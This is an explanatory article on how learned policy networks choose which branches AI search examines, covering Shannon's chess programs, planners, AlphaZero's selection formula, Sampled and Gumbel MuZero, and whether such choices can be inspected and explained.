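# Learned proposals in AI search: how they choose which branches are examined, and whether those choices can be inspected

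## What is a learned proposal, and what would it mean to inspect one?

In artificial intelligence, search means solving a problem by working through possible sequences of actions before choosing one. A chess program does this with moves, a route planner with roads, and a language model with the steps of an argument. Few interesting problems are small enough for a program to try every sequence, so it needs a way to choose which ones to examine. For decades programmers wrote rules for this, but many current systems use a trained neural network. A *learned proposal* is the network's output when that output determines which branches a search examines, or in what order. It is much harder to tell what a network will propose from its weights than to read a written rule, and the final answer doesn't show whether a good option was never proposed.

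### Search as a tree

A search starts from a *state*, a description of a situation, such as the position on a chessboard or the junction where a driver is waiting. An *action* leads from one state to another. *Unveiling Interesting Insights* (2025), a paper on automated knowledge discovery, describes these as a tree whose nodes are states and whose edges are actions. A *branch* is one possible continuation from a state, with everything that follows it. A search *expands* a state when it generates that state's continuations. The *branching factor* is the number of continuations per state, the *depth* is the number of actions from the start, and the *search budget* is the number of expansions, simulations or model calls the search may use.

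With branching factor *b* and depth *d*, the tree contains *b* to the power *d* paths. Thirty options at each of six steps make 30⁶, or 729 million paths. Three options at each of six steps make 3⁶, or 729. Dropping nine options in ten at every step has removed all but one path in a million. (A road map is kinder than this arithmetic suggests, because many routes meet at the same junction and a program need only keep the fastest way to each. In chess, too, different move orders reach the same position, but not nearly often enough to help.)

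*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) estimates that a typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so examining every line three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations. At one evaluation per microsecond, which Shannon considered very optimistic, a machine would need more than 16 minutes to choose a single move. A machine a thousand times as fast could search only about one move further for each side in the same time. Human masters examine far fewer positions. Shannon cites an experiment by the psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud, considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all.

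Shannon therefore distinguished two kinds of program. A type A program examines every variation to a fixed depth. A type B program uses a function, *h(P, M)*, to decide whether move *M* in position *P* is worth exploring. His *h* gives high values to checks, captures and attacks and low values to quiet moves, and the value a move needs to be explored rises with depth. He warned that the screening must not throw out moves that merely look bad, such as one that leaves a piece open to capture, because these are often very strong. This warning applies to every later version of the idea.

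### Generators and scorers

Learned systems split the work of *h* among several kinds of output. A *policy* gives each available action a probability. A *value estimate* predicts how good the outcome will be from a given state. A *scorer* rates partial solutions so the search can decide which to keep. Process reward models, which rate individual steps in a chain of reasoning, are scorers.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses one network to produce both a policy and a value estimate. Both feed a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows the tree one simulated pass at a time, and a selection formula weighs them against the number of passes a move has already had. In *Multiplayer AlphaZero*, Petosa and Balch (2019) rebuilt the program for small three-player games and measured how much the network helped. In three-player noughts and crosses on a 3-by-5 board, 50 passes with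 the network matched at least 3,000 passes without it. In a harder game, three-player Connect 4, the advantage was less consistent, and in one comparison the unguided search did better. The experiment switched the policy and value estimate on together, so it does not show how much of the reduction in passes came from the proposals alone.

In a board game, the rules supply the list of legal moves, and the network only has to rank them. A language model writing a proof has no such list, because nobody can write out every possible next sentence, so it has to generate the branches as well. *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (Mendes and Ritter, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which a policy model samples a fixed number of candidate actions and a value model rates the states they lead to. Much of the earlier work prompted a single language model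 to do both. Generating and ranking are still distinct jobs, because ranking cannot recover a candidate that the model did not generate.

Mendes and Ritter's results show that a system can be limited more by its scorer than by its generator. They used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which a system must find and buy an item that fits a short description. With GPT-3.5 Turbo generating actions and a small Llama model scoring them, the system completed 26.4 per cent of 500 tasks. Replacing the generator with the stronger GPT-4o left the figure almost unchanged, at 25.8 per cent, while keeping the original generator and using a stronger scorer raised it to 40.6 per cent. GPT-4o did help with some other scorers. It raised the figure from 35.6 to 38.8 per cent when GPT-3.5 Turbo did the scoring, and from 36.6 to 40.6 per cent when the scorer was the small Llama model after Mendes and Ritter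 had trained it for the job. The comparison covers only older models and one benchmark, but it shows why success rates alone are a poor measure of a generator, because a system can't benefit from good proposals that its scorer fails to recognise.

The methods have developed from Shannon's hand-written function to models that do all of this in prose. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, selective type B programs led computer chess until the 1970s, when type A programs overtook them with more processing power and better brute-force algorithms. Hand-written heuristics, rules that estimate the distance to a goal, remained in use in automated planning, where a program computes a sequence of actions from a known start to a goal. In the 2010s, AlphaGo and AlphaZero replaced them with trained policy networks for board games. Language models followed, in methods such as Tree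 of Thoughts (2023), where the model proposes reasoning steps and an ordinary search program keeps the tree. Reasoning models work without that separate program. They write a long chain of thought in which they may try a step, abandon it and try another. Some recent work returns to readable rules. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025) have a language model write a heuristic as program code, which people can read and test, and then run a conventional search without calling the model again.

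### Exclusion and postponement

A proposal can keep a branch from being examined in two ways. *Exclusion* means the search never generates the branch, or permanently drops it. *Postponement* means the search examines the branch late, if any search budget remains. Two planners with hand-written proposals show the difference more clearly than most learned systems do.

FF, a planner that did very well in a competition in 2000, excludes some actions from its search. At each state it solves a simplified version of the problem, in which no action ever undoes anything, and marks as "helpful" the actions that would achieve one of the simplified plan's first goals. It then ignores the others. *The FF Planning System* (2011) reports that on one large scheduling task, the planner looked at 637 states with 523,030 successors, of which only 7,663 counted as helpful. That is about 12 per state instead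 of about 820, and FF was orders of magnitude faster than its competitors in this domain. On some tasks the pruning removes every solution, so FF falls back on a complete search when the pruned one fails.

Fast Downward, a later planner, uses the same kind of hint to postpone some states. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes two queues, one holding all the successors found so far and the other only the preferred ones. The search takes the next state from each queue in turn. The preferred queue is far shorter, so its states come up much sooner, but the other states remain in the long queue. The planner also discards states that its main heuristic rates as hopeless. This rating can be wrong, so when no other states remain, the planner checks it with a sound method before declaring the problem unsolvable.

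Whether a search ever returns to a postponed branch depends on its budget. *Dream-COP* (2026) applies a learned policy to the discovery of algorithms for optimisation problems. Each search step revises a candidate, and the policy decides which branch, or line of revisions, to continue. On a travelling-salesman problem, the policy left its first branch after two failed evaluations, tried three others, and returned to the first at step 17 of a possible 24. On a packing problem, it divided its 24 steps among six branches as 8, 6, 1, 3, 5 and 1, where a fixed rule would have given each branch four. For the user who receives the answer, giving a branch only one step is close to excluding it. But a larger budget can allow the search to continue a postponed branch, which is not true of a branch it has discarded or never generated.

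LevinTS, an algorithm from *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018), uses a policy to decide which branches to postpone, and it guarantees a strict upper limit on the number of states it expands before reaching a solution. The policy may be a trained network.

Searches built on language models commonly use the model both to generate candidates and to help choose among them. In *Policy of Thoughts* (2026), each expansion generates a fixed number of candidate thoughts. The model's *prior*, the probability it gives a candidate before the search has gathered any evidence, then helps determine which of them to pursue. The search can choose only from the generated thoughts, which form the *candidate set*. A thought with a low prior is still in this set and can be pursued later, but the search may end first, since it stops as soon as one attempt earns a perfect reward.

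Excluding moves from a search can be harmless. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner that is not a goal can never move again, so a search loses nothing by leaving such moves out. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) uses this example for policies that define their candidate sets with explicit rules. One language model writes and revises the rules while another looks for solvable tasks on which they fail. Widening a candidate set never breaks a policy that already works, although it can leave more to search. Narrowing one can remove a solution, so anyone checking such a policy for lost solutions can concentrate on the revisions that narrowed a set.

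### What an inspector may want to know

Suppose a navigation program recommends the motorway to the airport, and a trained network chose which roads the program examined. The driver knows of another road along the river and wants to know what happened to it in the search. That question could mean any of three things.

The driver may want a *record of what was examined*, listing which roads the program looked at, in what order, and how much of its budget each one took. The record would show whether the river road was excluded, postponed, or examined and rejected. Saving it mostly requires storage, but reading it is hard. Baier and Kaisers point out in *Explainable Search* that even the algorithm's designer has trouble debugging a tree with thousands of nodes, and that an end user cannot follow it in real time.

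Or the driver may want *the reason for the preference*, and a number is not enough to explain that. In *Explainable Planning*, Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) reject "because it got me closer to the goal" as an answer to "why did you do that?" *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (2018) finds that the heuristic scores of the states a planner selected are little help. It recommends comparing the plan with the one the user would have chosen, on a stated measure. For example, the motorway may be quicker and the river road free of tolls, in which case the disagreement is about time and money. The review *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020) describes WHY-Plan, a method by Korpan and Epstein that makes this kind of comparison for robots. It answers "Why does your plan go this way?" by contrasting the robot's objectives with a person's.

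With a learned proposal, we can ask both why the search preferred the motorway after examining both roads and why the network proposed the motorway in the first place. Search statistics can partly answer the first question. Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, built a program that turns these statistics into sentences. For one position in the board game Gomoku, it reported that the chosen move had an estimated 54.91 per cent chance of winning, that 95 other moves had higher estimates, and that a further statistic, drawn from simulations in which a move occurs later on, had influenced the result. That search used no neural network. If a network had supplied the priors, the same statistics would have included its probabilities but would not have explained why the network assigned them.

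Finally, the driver may want to know *what the omitted branch would have yielded*, in this case how long the river road would have taken. If the search never went there, its record cannot contain the answer, and somebody has to run a new search. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues) describes a way to do this for planners. The user's question is turned into a restricted version of the original problem, here one in which the route must use the river road, and the planner solves that. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts from a saved search tree. A language model interprets the question, and a hand-written check determines whether the tree holds enough evidence. If it does not, the program grows the tree from the relevant point before the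 language model answers. On 21 questions about a small grid game, the check was right every time, but the language model correctly identified the action in question only 15 times. The test did not evaluate the added search separately.

Even a correct system of this kind has two limits when the proposals are learned. First, if the new search uses the same network, it starts down the river road but may miss a good turn further on, for the same reason the first search missed the road. Second, someone has to name the missing branch, so a driver who has never heard of the river road will not ask about it.

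## How does a policy network steer Monte Carlo tree search?

A search that postpones a branch instead of excluding it can still find that branch without anyone pointing it out, provided the budget lasts long enough. In AlphaZero and similar programs, a short formula determines how long that takes by combining the network's prior for a move with what the search has found out about the move so far. The formula is part of Monte Carlo tree search, which makes repeated passes through the tree called *simulations*. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position to the edge of the tree, evaluates the position there, and updates the statistics for the moves along the way. The term *simulation* comes from programs that judged a position by playing partly random games from it to the end.

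### One simulation

For each move in the tree, the program stores three numbers. The prior, *P*, is the probability the policy assigns to the move. The visit count, *n*, is the number of simulations that have gone through the move. The mean value, *Q*, is the average result of those simulations, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

A simulation begins with *selection*. From the current position, called the *root*, the program takes the move with the highest selection score and repeats this in each position that follows until it reaches one outside the tree. *Expansion* adds that position to the tree. The program runs the network on it once, sets the probability of every illegal move to zero, rescales the rest so that they sum to one, and stores them as priors. The same run provides the *evaluation*, the network's value estimate for the position. If the game is already over, the program uses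 the actual result instead. Finally, in *backup*, the program retraces its path, adds one to each visit count, and averages the new value into each *Q*. It reverses the sign at every other step because a good result for one player is a bad one for the opponent.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a slightly different search in the earlier program, AlphaGo, which expanded a position only after enough simulations had reached it. AlphaGo also averaged the network's value estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end by a faster, weaker policy. When its time ran out, it chose the move with the most visits rather than the highest *Q*, since a high average from two or three simulations may be a fluke. A move without visits therefore could not be played, however good it was. If the most-visited move did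 not also have the highest *Q*, AlphaGo searched for longer.

The priors make the search very selective. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish, a leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero lost none of their 100 games. The paper compares this selectivity to Shannon's type B proposal. It also suggests that averaging the network's value estimates over a large subtree helps, because their errors tend to cancel out. A conventional chess search instead takes the best value at each level, which can carry the largest error to the root.

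### The selection score

The score of move *a* in position *s* is

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

*Q* favours moves that have done well so far. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves the search has rarely visited. *N(s)* is the total visits to all moves in the position, so every move's bonus rises slowly as the search continues. *n(s, a)* counts visits to this move, so its bonus drops each time the search selects it. The prior scales the bonus, and the constant *c* sets how much the bonus matters compared with *Q*.

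Because the square root grows without limit, every move with a prior above zero eventually gets a visit. The network can postpone a legal move but can't exclude it. (This changes when there are too many actions to list and the search works from a sampled candidate set.) "Eventually" can be a very long time, though. Suppose *c* is 1.5, and a favoured move with a prior of 0.9 and a value of 0.5 has taken nearly all the visits so far. A rival move has had none, and the program counts its value as 0 until it has. After *N* visits the scores are roughly:

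- favoured move: 0.5 + 1.35 / √N
- rival: 1.5 · P · √N

The rival gets its first visit after about 1,300 visits if its prior is 0.01, and after about 113,000 if its prior is 0.001. Ignoring the favoured move's small remaining bonus, the number of visits needed is (gap in value / (*c* × rival's prior))², which is why a prior ten times smaller makes the wait nearly a hundred times longer.

The gap in value depends on an assumption, because the search has no evidence about a move it has never tried. Frankston and Howard (2026), in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*, set it to zero in their version of the algorithm. Other choices change the result enormously:

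| Value assumed for an unvisited move | Visits before the first try, prior 0.01 | Visits before the first try, prior 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (a certain loss) | about 10,200 | about 1,000,000 |
| 0 | about 1,300 | about 113,000 |
| 0.25 | about 440 | about 29,500 |
| 0.5 (level with the favoured move) | about 90 | about 900 |

Starting untried moves at a value of zero also makes the search behave differently when the player is ahead and when it is behind. If the favoured move is worth 0.5, zero is a pessimistic guess about the other moves, and the search stays narrow. If the favoured move is worth −0.5, every untried move looks better, and the search tries them all within a few dozen simulations. The priors could be identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the priors would not be able to tell which moves the search will reach.

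A single visit is also a shallow examination, because it gives only the network's estimate of the position immediately after the move. If that estimate is 0.8, the rival move now has the highest score, and the program keeps running simulations through it. The visit halves the move's bonus, so if the estimate is 0, a rival with a prior of 0.01 isn't tried again until about 4,800 visits. A sacrifice whose benefit appears only five moves later may well get a low first estimate, so Shannon's warning about moves that merely look bad applies to the value estimate as well as the prior.

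AlphaZero had a minute per move in its match against Stockfish. At 80,000 positions per second, the root would reach 113,000 visits in under a second and a half, so even a prior of 0.001 did little to keep a move from being examined there. But the same formula applies at every position in the tree, and a position several moves down may get only a few hundred visits in the whole minute. At that depth, a prior that would be harmless at the root can leave a strong reply by the opponent unexamined.

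### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised commentators and helped it win. Google reported after the match that a human player would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing that move.

The published version of AlphaGo, which beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015, took its priors from a network trained on human games. If the 1 in 10,000 figure came from a network trained this way, the move had a prior of about 0.0001 and the search chose it anyway. This is plausible, but Google did not identify the figure as the prior, and the version Lee faced may have had a different design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats the odds without mentioning human players, so readers could easily mistake them for the program's own estimate.

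Nobody can say how hard the prior was to overcome without the search statistics for that position. With the values in the worked example, a move with a prior of 0.0001 would first be tried after about 11 million visits, or after about 9,000 if untried moves started with the same value as the favoured one. AlphaGo also adjusted the network's probabilities with a temperature setting before using them as priors, which can raise the low ones.

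Google gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost. A low prior on an opponent's reply is more dangerous than a low prior at the root, because the reply is deeper in the tree and gets fewer visits. The published odds are not enough to establish that a low prior on move 78 caused the loss.

### Learning from visit counts

AlphaGo's designers trained two policy networks. One learned from about 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong human players, and got 57 per cent of them right. The other started as a copy of the first and improved by playing earlier versions of itself, until it won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Yet the search worked better with priors from the weaker network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people choose a varied range of promising moves, while the stronger network had learned to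 concentrate on the single best one. A network that plays better may guide the search worse if it gives too little probability to alternatives the search should examine.

Its successors did without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and Simonyan, in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, introduced AlphaGo Zero, whose network learns to predict the program's own choice of moves. Better predictions strengthen the next search, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to predict. AlphaZero uses the same loop. It begins with random weights and plays against itself, running a search of 800 simulations for each move and choosing moves in proportion to their visits. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

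(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here *v* is the network's value estimate and *z* is the result of the game, so the first term is smallest when the estimate is accurate. *π(a)* is move *a*'s share of the visits and *p(a)* is the network's probability for that move, so the middle term is smallest when the two match. The last term penalizes large network weights, *θ*, and *k* sets the strength of the penalty.

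This loop can entrench a preference. The rival with a prior of 0.01 needs about 1,300 visits to get its first try, so a fresh search of 800 simulations never reaches it. Training then shifts some of its probability to the moves the search did visit. If its prior falls to 0.005, its first try takes about 4,800 visits. The rival went untried only because the budget was too small, so it may still be the best move on the board. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) identifies this weakness. The training target can improve only for moves that the search has tried at least once, and the selection rule is deterministic, so a bigger budget may be the only way to reach some untried moves.

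Training can still correct the network's preference for a weaker move. If the favoured move keeps losing games, its value falls closer to the rival's, and the search tries the rival sooner. At a value of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the rival gets its first visit after about 180 simulations, well within the budget. The network may also learn from similar positions that moves like the rival are good. A preference for a good move over a better one is the most likely to survive, because the results show no sign of a problem.

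AlphaZero's main safeguard is random noise, which it adds to the priors at the root during training. The noise comes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random probabilities that sum to one. A parameter, α, controls how evenly they are spread. Silver and colleagues set α to 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of legal moves. Such small values put most of the noise on a few arbitrary moves instead of spreading it thinly over all of them. If noise makes up a quarter of the mixture and a draw puts 0.4 on a rival move whose prior is 0.001, that move's prior rises to about 0.1 for that search, and its first visit comes after about 22 simulations instead of 113,000.

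The noise only gives a move some extra visits. If the network badly underrates the resulting position, the search will soon abandon the move again. Noise is also added only at the root, so a move deeper in the tree gets none until a game reaches the position where that move can be played. A common opening position will be the root of many searches and get many different draws of noise, but a rare middlegame position may get just one.

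### Search as regularised policy optimisation

The selection formula was handcrafted, and for years its success was only partly explained. Grill and colleagues showed that it approximately finds the probabilities that maximise expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. Machine learning researchers call this *regularised policy optimisation*.

The argument begins by rewriting the formula in terms of visit shares. Let *A* be the number of available moves. Define the visit share of a move, with one extra visit per move to avoid dividing by zero, as

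V(a) = (1 + n(a)) / (A + N)

and let

λ = c · √N / (A + N)

The selection score then becomes

Q(a) + λ · P(a) / V(a)

Now take any set of probabilities *y* over the moves and rate it by

F(y) = Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · Σ P(a) log(P(a) / y(a))

The first sum is the expected value of choosing a move according to *y*. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far *y* is from the prior. It is zero when the two are equal and becomes large when *y* assigns almost no probability to a move with a substantial prior. Neglecting a move with a tiny prior adds very little to the divergence.

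When *y(a)* increases slightly, *F* rises at a rate of *Q(a) + λ · P(a) / y(a)*. With the visit shares in place of *y*, this rate is exactly the selection score. An extra visit to one move also lowers the shares of the others, but this doesn't change which move has the highest score. Because the search picks that move, each simulation goes where it raises *F* fastest.

Frankston and Howard give a short way to find the best *y*. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't improve *F*, so the rate of increase must be the same for every move. Call this common score *u*. Rearranging gives

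y(a) = λ · P(a) / (u − Q(a))

with *u* chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. They illustrate how an ordinary search approaches this state with two slot machines that each pay +1 or −1, one winning 60 per cent of the time and the other 40. As the plays add up, the two selection scores converge. The search never abandons the worse machine, but that machine's share of the plays shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

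For large *N*, *λ* is close to *c*/√N, so a hundred times as many visits cut the weight of the penalty to a tenth. With *c* at 1.5, *λ* is about 0.015 after 10,000 visits and 0.0015 after a million. If the search in the worked example already has accurate value estimates of 0.8 for the rival, 0.5 for the favoured move and 0 for every other move, and *λ* is taken as *c*/√N, the optimal policy gives the rival 54 per cent of the probability after 100 visits and 95 per cent after 10,000, despite its prior of 0.01. A low prior therefore does little to hold a move back once the search has an accurate estimate of its value, and the long waits in the table occur because the search lacks that estimate.

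The approximation is also least useful for low-prior moves. If the *Q* values stay fixed, each move's visit share is within (A − 1)/(A + N) of the optimal policy. For 35 moves and 800 simulations, that bound is about 0.04, which is small enough for the main candidates but four times the rival move's prior. In a real search, the *Q* values keep changing, so the bound's assumption doesn't hold.

Grill and colleagues therefore proposed calculating the optimal policy exactly and using it in place of visit counts. They used it to choose the move to play, to choose moves inside the search, and as the training target. They tested it on a scaled-down version of MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that also learns a model of its environment. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which has at most 18 actions, the new version scored much higher than the original with 5 simulations per step, and the two reached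 similar scores from about 24. Most of the gain came from the new training target with 5 simulations, and from using the policy inside the search with 50. The researchers had tuned the settings for the original program, so the comparison didn't favour the new one. However, the tests covered video games and simulated robots, and did not measure whether good moves with low priors survived training.

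In the worked example, the exact policy gives the rival a target of about 0.001 after 800 simulations instead of zero. If the search also samples its moves from this policy, it will more likely than not try the rival at least once. Until then, the calculation still uses the assumed value of zero, because the search must visit a move to estimate its value.

### Optimised posterior policies

Frankston and Howard took the idea further in 2026 with RMCTS, an algorithm that drops the selection score. It uses one simulation to evaluate a position and divides the rest among the moves in proportion to their priors, then does the same at each position below. After building the whole tree, it calculates the optimal policy at every position, working up from the bottom.

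A simple game shows why RMCTS has to start its calculation at the bottom of the tree. Going left earns 1, and going right leads to a second choice, between −3 and 2. If the priors are even, an average weighted by the priors makes going right worth −0.5, so left looks better. RMCTS solves the second choice first and puts 99.6 per cent of the probability on the 2. Going right is then worth about 1.98, and with a budget of 1,003 simulations the final policy chooses it 98.4 per cent of the time.

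RMCTS was designed for speed. An ordinary search must finish one simulation before it can choose the next, whereas RMCTS can send all the positions at a given depth to the network together. On a desktop computer, a search of 1,024 simulations from one Othello position took 8.9 milliseconds with RMCTS and 390 with ordinary search. The advantage was smaller when the program searched many games at once, as it does in training. Still, across Othello, Connect 4 and Dots and Boxes, networks trained with RMCTS matched those trained with ordinary search in about a third of the time.

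With 800 simulations, the new method gives seven or eight to a move with a prior of 0.01, whatever value the program would have assumed for that move. A move with a prior of 0.001 gets one simulation in about four out of five searches, because the algorithm rounds fractions up or down at random. In the worked example, the ordinary search would not have tried either move.

But RMCTS fixes the number of simulations for each move before seeing any results, so it can't send more to an unlikely move that starts well, as an ordinary search would. If that move is good only because of a follow-up that also has a prior of 0.01, the follow-up gets a simulation in only about 7 per cent of searches. When a move gets no simulations, RMCTS sets its probability in the final policy to zero, so the training target from that search again treats an unexamined move as a bad one.

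## What happens when there are too many actions to list?

AlphaZero's selection formula eventually reaches every legal move, but only because there are few enough moves for the program to store a prior for each. Go has at most 362 actions, counting the pass. A simulated humanoid robot with 21 controls, each limited to seven settings, has about 560 million billion possible actions, and a real joint can take any angle in its range. With so many actions, a program has to pick a set of candidates before it searches, and it never visits an action outside that set, however large the search budget is.

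### Searching a sample

*Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) adapts MuZero to problems of this size. Whenever the resulting program, Sampled MuZero, adds a position to the tree, it draws *K* actions at random from a *proposal distribution*, β, and searches only among those. In this paper, β is the policy, sometimes adjusted with a temperature setting. The same action can be drawn more than once.

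Sampling brings in a bias. An action with a high probability is more likely to enter the candidate set, and if the search then uses the same probability as the action's prior, the policy's preference counts twice. Sampled MuZero corrects for this by changing the prior in the selection formula:

corrected prior of *a* ∝ (k(a) / K) · π(a) / β(a)

Here *k(a)* is the number of draws that produced action *a*, *π(a)* is the policy's probability for it, and *β(a)* is the chance of getting it on any one draw.

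Suppose the policy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the program draws twice from the policy, getting A and C. Without the correction, their priors (rescaled to sum to one) would be 0.71 and 0.29. With it, they are 0.5 each, because *π* and *β* cancel and only the shares of the draws remain. A's higher probability has already had its effect by making A more likely to be drawn. Averaged over every possible pair of draws, C's corrected prior is 0.2, the probability the policy gives it, while its uncorrected prior is about 0.145. If the program had drawn A and C from a uniform distribution instead, the policy would not have affected the draws, and the correction would set the priors to 0.71 and 0.29.

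Hubert and colleagues tested the correction on a task in which the 21-control humanoid learns to run. The correction helped most when the program sampled only a few actions. Its advantage shrank when the program evaluated every sampled action before starting the search, because the search then relied more on the values and less on the priors.

They also proved that as *K* grows, the search's results converge on those of a search over all the actions. In a single search with a small *K*, though, chance decides whether a low-probability action is considered at all. A move with a probability of 0.001 has a 4.9 per cent chance of appearing among 50 draws from the policy, and if it isn't drawn, the search can't visit it. If it is drawn, its corrected prior is at least 0.02, and in the worked example from the previous section it would get its first visit after about 360 visits, compared with 113,000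 in AlphaZero.

The number of draws needed varies a lot between tasks. In Go, a program that drew 50 of the 362 actions came close to the strength of one that considered them all, although the researchers trained only one program at each setting. In Ms. Pac-Man, which has 18 actions, two draws were too few and three were nearly enough. On the humanoid task, three draws were enough to learn a good policy, and more than ten brought no further improvement. These figures measure average performance, which could stay high even if the sample usually missed a move that matters in only a few positions.

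### Choosing candidates and halving them

Instead of sampling actions at random, a program could always examine the most probable ones. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, show how this can fail with an example that uses the same three probabilities. Let A and B be worth 0 and C be worth 1. Choosing at random according to the policy yields 0.2 on average. A search restricted to the two most probable actions never examines C, so it yields 0, which is worse than not searching. Two random draws include C 36 per cent of the time, or 49 per cent if the program can't draw the same action twice.

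Their program, Gumbel MuZero, draws without repeats by means of a short trick. It takes the logarithm of each action's probability, adds a random number *g(a)* from a Gumbel distribution, and keeps the actions with the highest totals. It then searches these candidates for the one with the highest

g(a) + log π(a) + σ(q(a))

where *q(a)* is the action's estimated value and *σ* is an increasing function that gives the value more weight as visits accumulate. The random numbers are the same ones that produced the candidates, and this matters for the proof that the search improves on the policy. The candidate with the highest *g(a) + log π(a)* is equivalent to a single random draw from the policy. Adding *σ(q(a))* can replace it only with a candidate of higher value. If the value estimates are accurate, the chosen action is therefore at least as good, on average, as one drawn from the policy.

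The guarantee is relative to the program's own policy, not to the best action available. If C had a probability of 0.0001, the two candidates would almost never include it, but the guarantee would still hold.

Gumbel MuZero divides its simulation budget among the candidates by *sequential halving*. It gives every candidate the same number of simulations, drops the worse half, and repeats with the rest. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) applies the method to chemical separation and gives the allocation for 200 simulations. Sixteen candidates get three simulations each, the best eight get six more, the best four get 12 more, and the last two get 28 more. Half the candidates are therefore dropped permanently after three simulations each, whereas AlphaZero might have returned to them.

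In training, Gumbel MuZero assumes that each unvisited action is worth as much as the policy's average, whereas AlphaZero gives unvisited actions a target of zero. In the example, if the search examines A and B and finds both worthless, Gumbel MuZero credits C with the average of 0.2, and training raises C's probability even though the search never tried it. In practice, the program estimates that average partly from the network's own value estimate, so an action that the network undervalues in both its policy and its value estimate benefits much less.

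The method helps when simulations are scarce. On a 9-by-9 Go board, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or exceeded MuZero. *Planning in Branch-and-Bound* (2025) adopts the same search for exact optimisation problems because the search still improves on the policy when there are few simulations relative to the number of actions.

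### Continuous control

A robot's controls have no natural list of settings, so many programs use a Gaussian policy, a bell curve for each control, and draw candidate settings from it. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) argues that this works poorly with search. The search picks one of a few candidates, usually one some way from the centre of the curve. Training can make that candidate more probable by moving the curve or by widening it. The widening tends to persist, which makes the robot's movements jittery. Hubert and colleagues had also found Gaussian policies harder to train, and used seven fixed settings per control for their main results.

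The new method divides each control's range into 31 settings. The policy gives each setting of each control its own probability, so the program doesn't have to list every combination. For each control, the program ranks the settings with the Gumbel trick. It combines the top-ranked settings of all the controls into one candidate, the second-ranked settings into another, and so on until it has eight. It then runs a search of 16 simulations to choose one. The program raises the probabilities of the chosen candidate's settings and their neighbours, keeps that candidate, draws seven new ones and searches again.

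The second round lets the search change its own set of candidates, so it can improve on a poor first set. Across 14 difficult humanoid tasks, adding this round raised the average normalised score from 0.667 to 0.743. Four rounds gave only 0.689, possibly because the proposals had become too concentrated. The number of candidates and simulations mattered more. On standing, walking and running tasks with a maximum score of 1,000, the average was 728 with eight candidates and 16 simulations per round, 594 with half as many of each, and 297 with a quarter as many. The experiment changed both quantities together, so it can't separate their effects.

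Ranking each control separately also limits which combinations the search can compare. In the first round, no two candidates share a setting for any control, so the search can't hold one leg still and try several movements of the other. The method did worse than the best alternative at crawling, sitting and the harder of two balancing tasks, but the experiments don't establish whether the separate ranking was the reason.

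### Thirty-two stops out of 1,125

Unlike these experiments, *Learning-Guided Planning in Large Dynamic Action Spaces* (Tao and Wang, 2026) compares the value of a good proposal with that of the search that follows it, by removing each in turn. Tao and Wang simulated a field of 250 battery-powered sensors and one vehicle that recharges them wirelessly. Wherever the vehicle stops, it charges every sensor within 30 metres. A sensor whose battery runs out cannot be revived, and they measured success by the share of sensors still alive after 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

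At the first decision the vehicle has about 1,125 possible stops, which the program calculates from the sensors' positions. The program rebuilds this list whenever the vehicle needs a new destination. A small network scores all the stops, and the program draws 32 times from the resulting probabilities, typically getting 24 to 32 different stops. It corrects the priors as Sampled MuZero does, then simulates 2,048 transitions, each consisting of one trip and charge, to compare what would follow from each stop. A second network estimates the final survival rate from the states at the edge of the tree.

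In ten scenarios, Tao and Wang compared the full program with versions that had one part removed, using the same ten sensor fields each time. Replacing the learned proposal with a uniform one reduced survival by 8.8 percentage points, or about 22 sensors, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7.6 to 9.9 points. The full program did better in all ten scenarios. Without the search, the vehicle went straight to the network's top-rated stop. This reduced survival by 1.4 points, or 3.5 sensors, with an interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, and the vehicle travelled 23 per cent farther.

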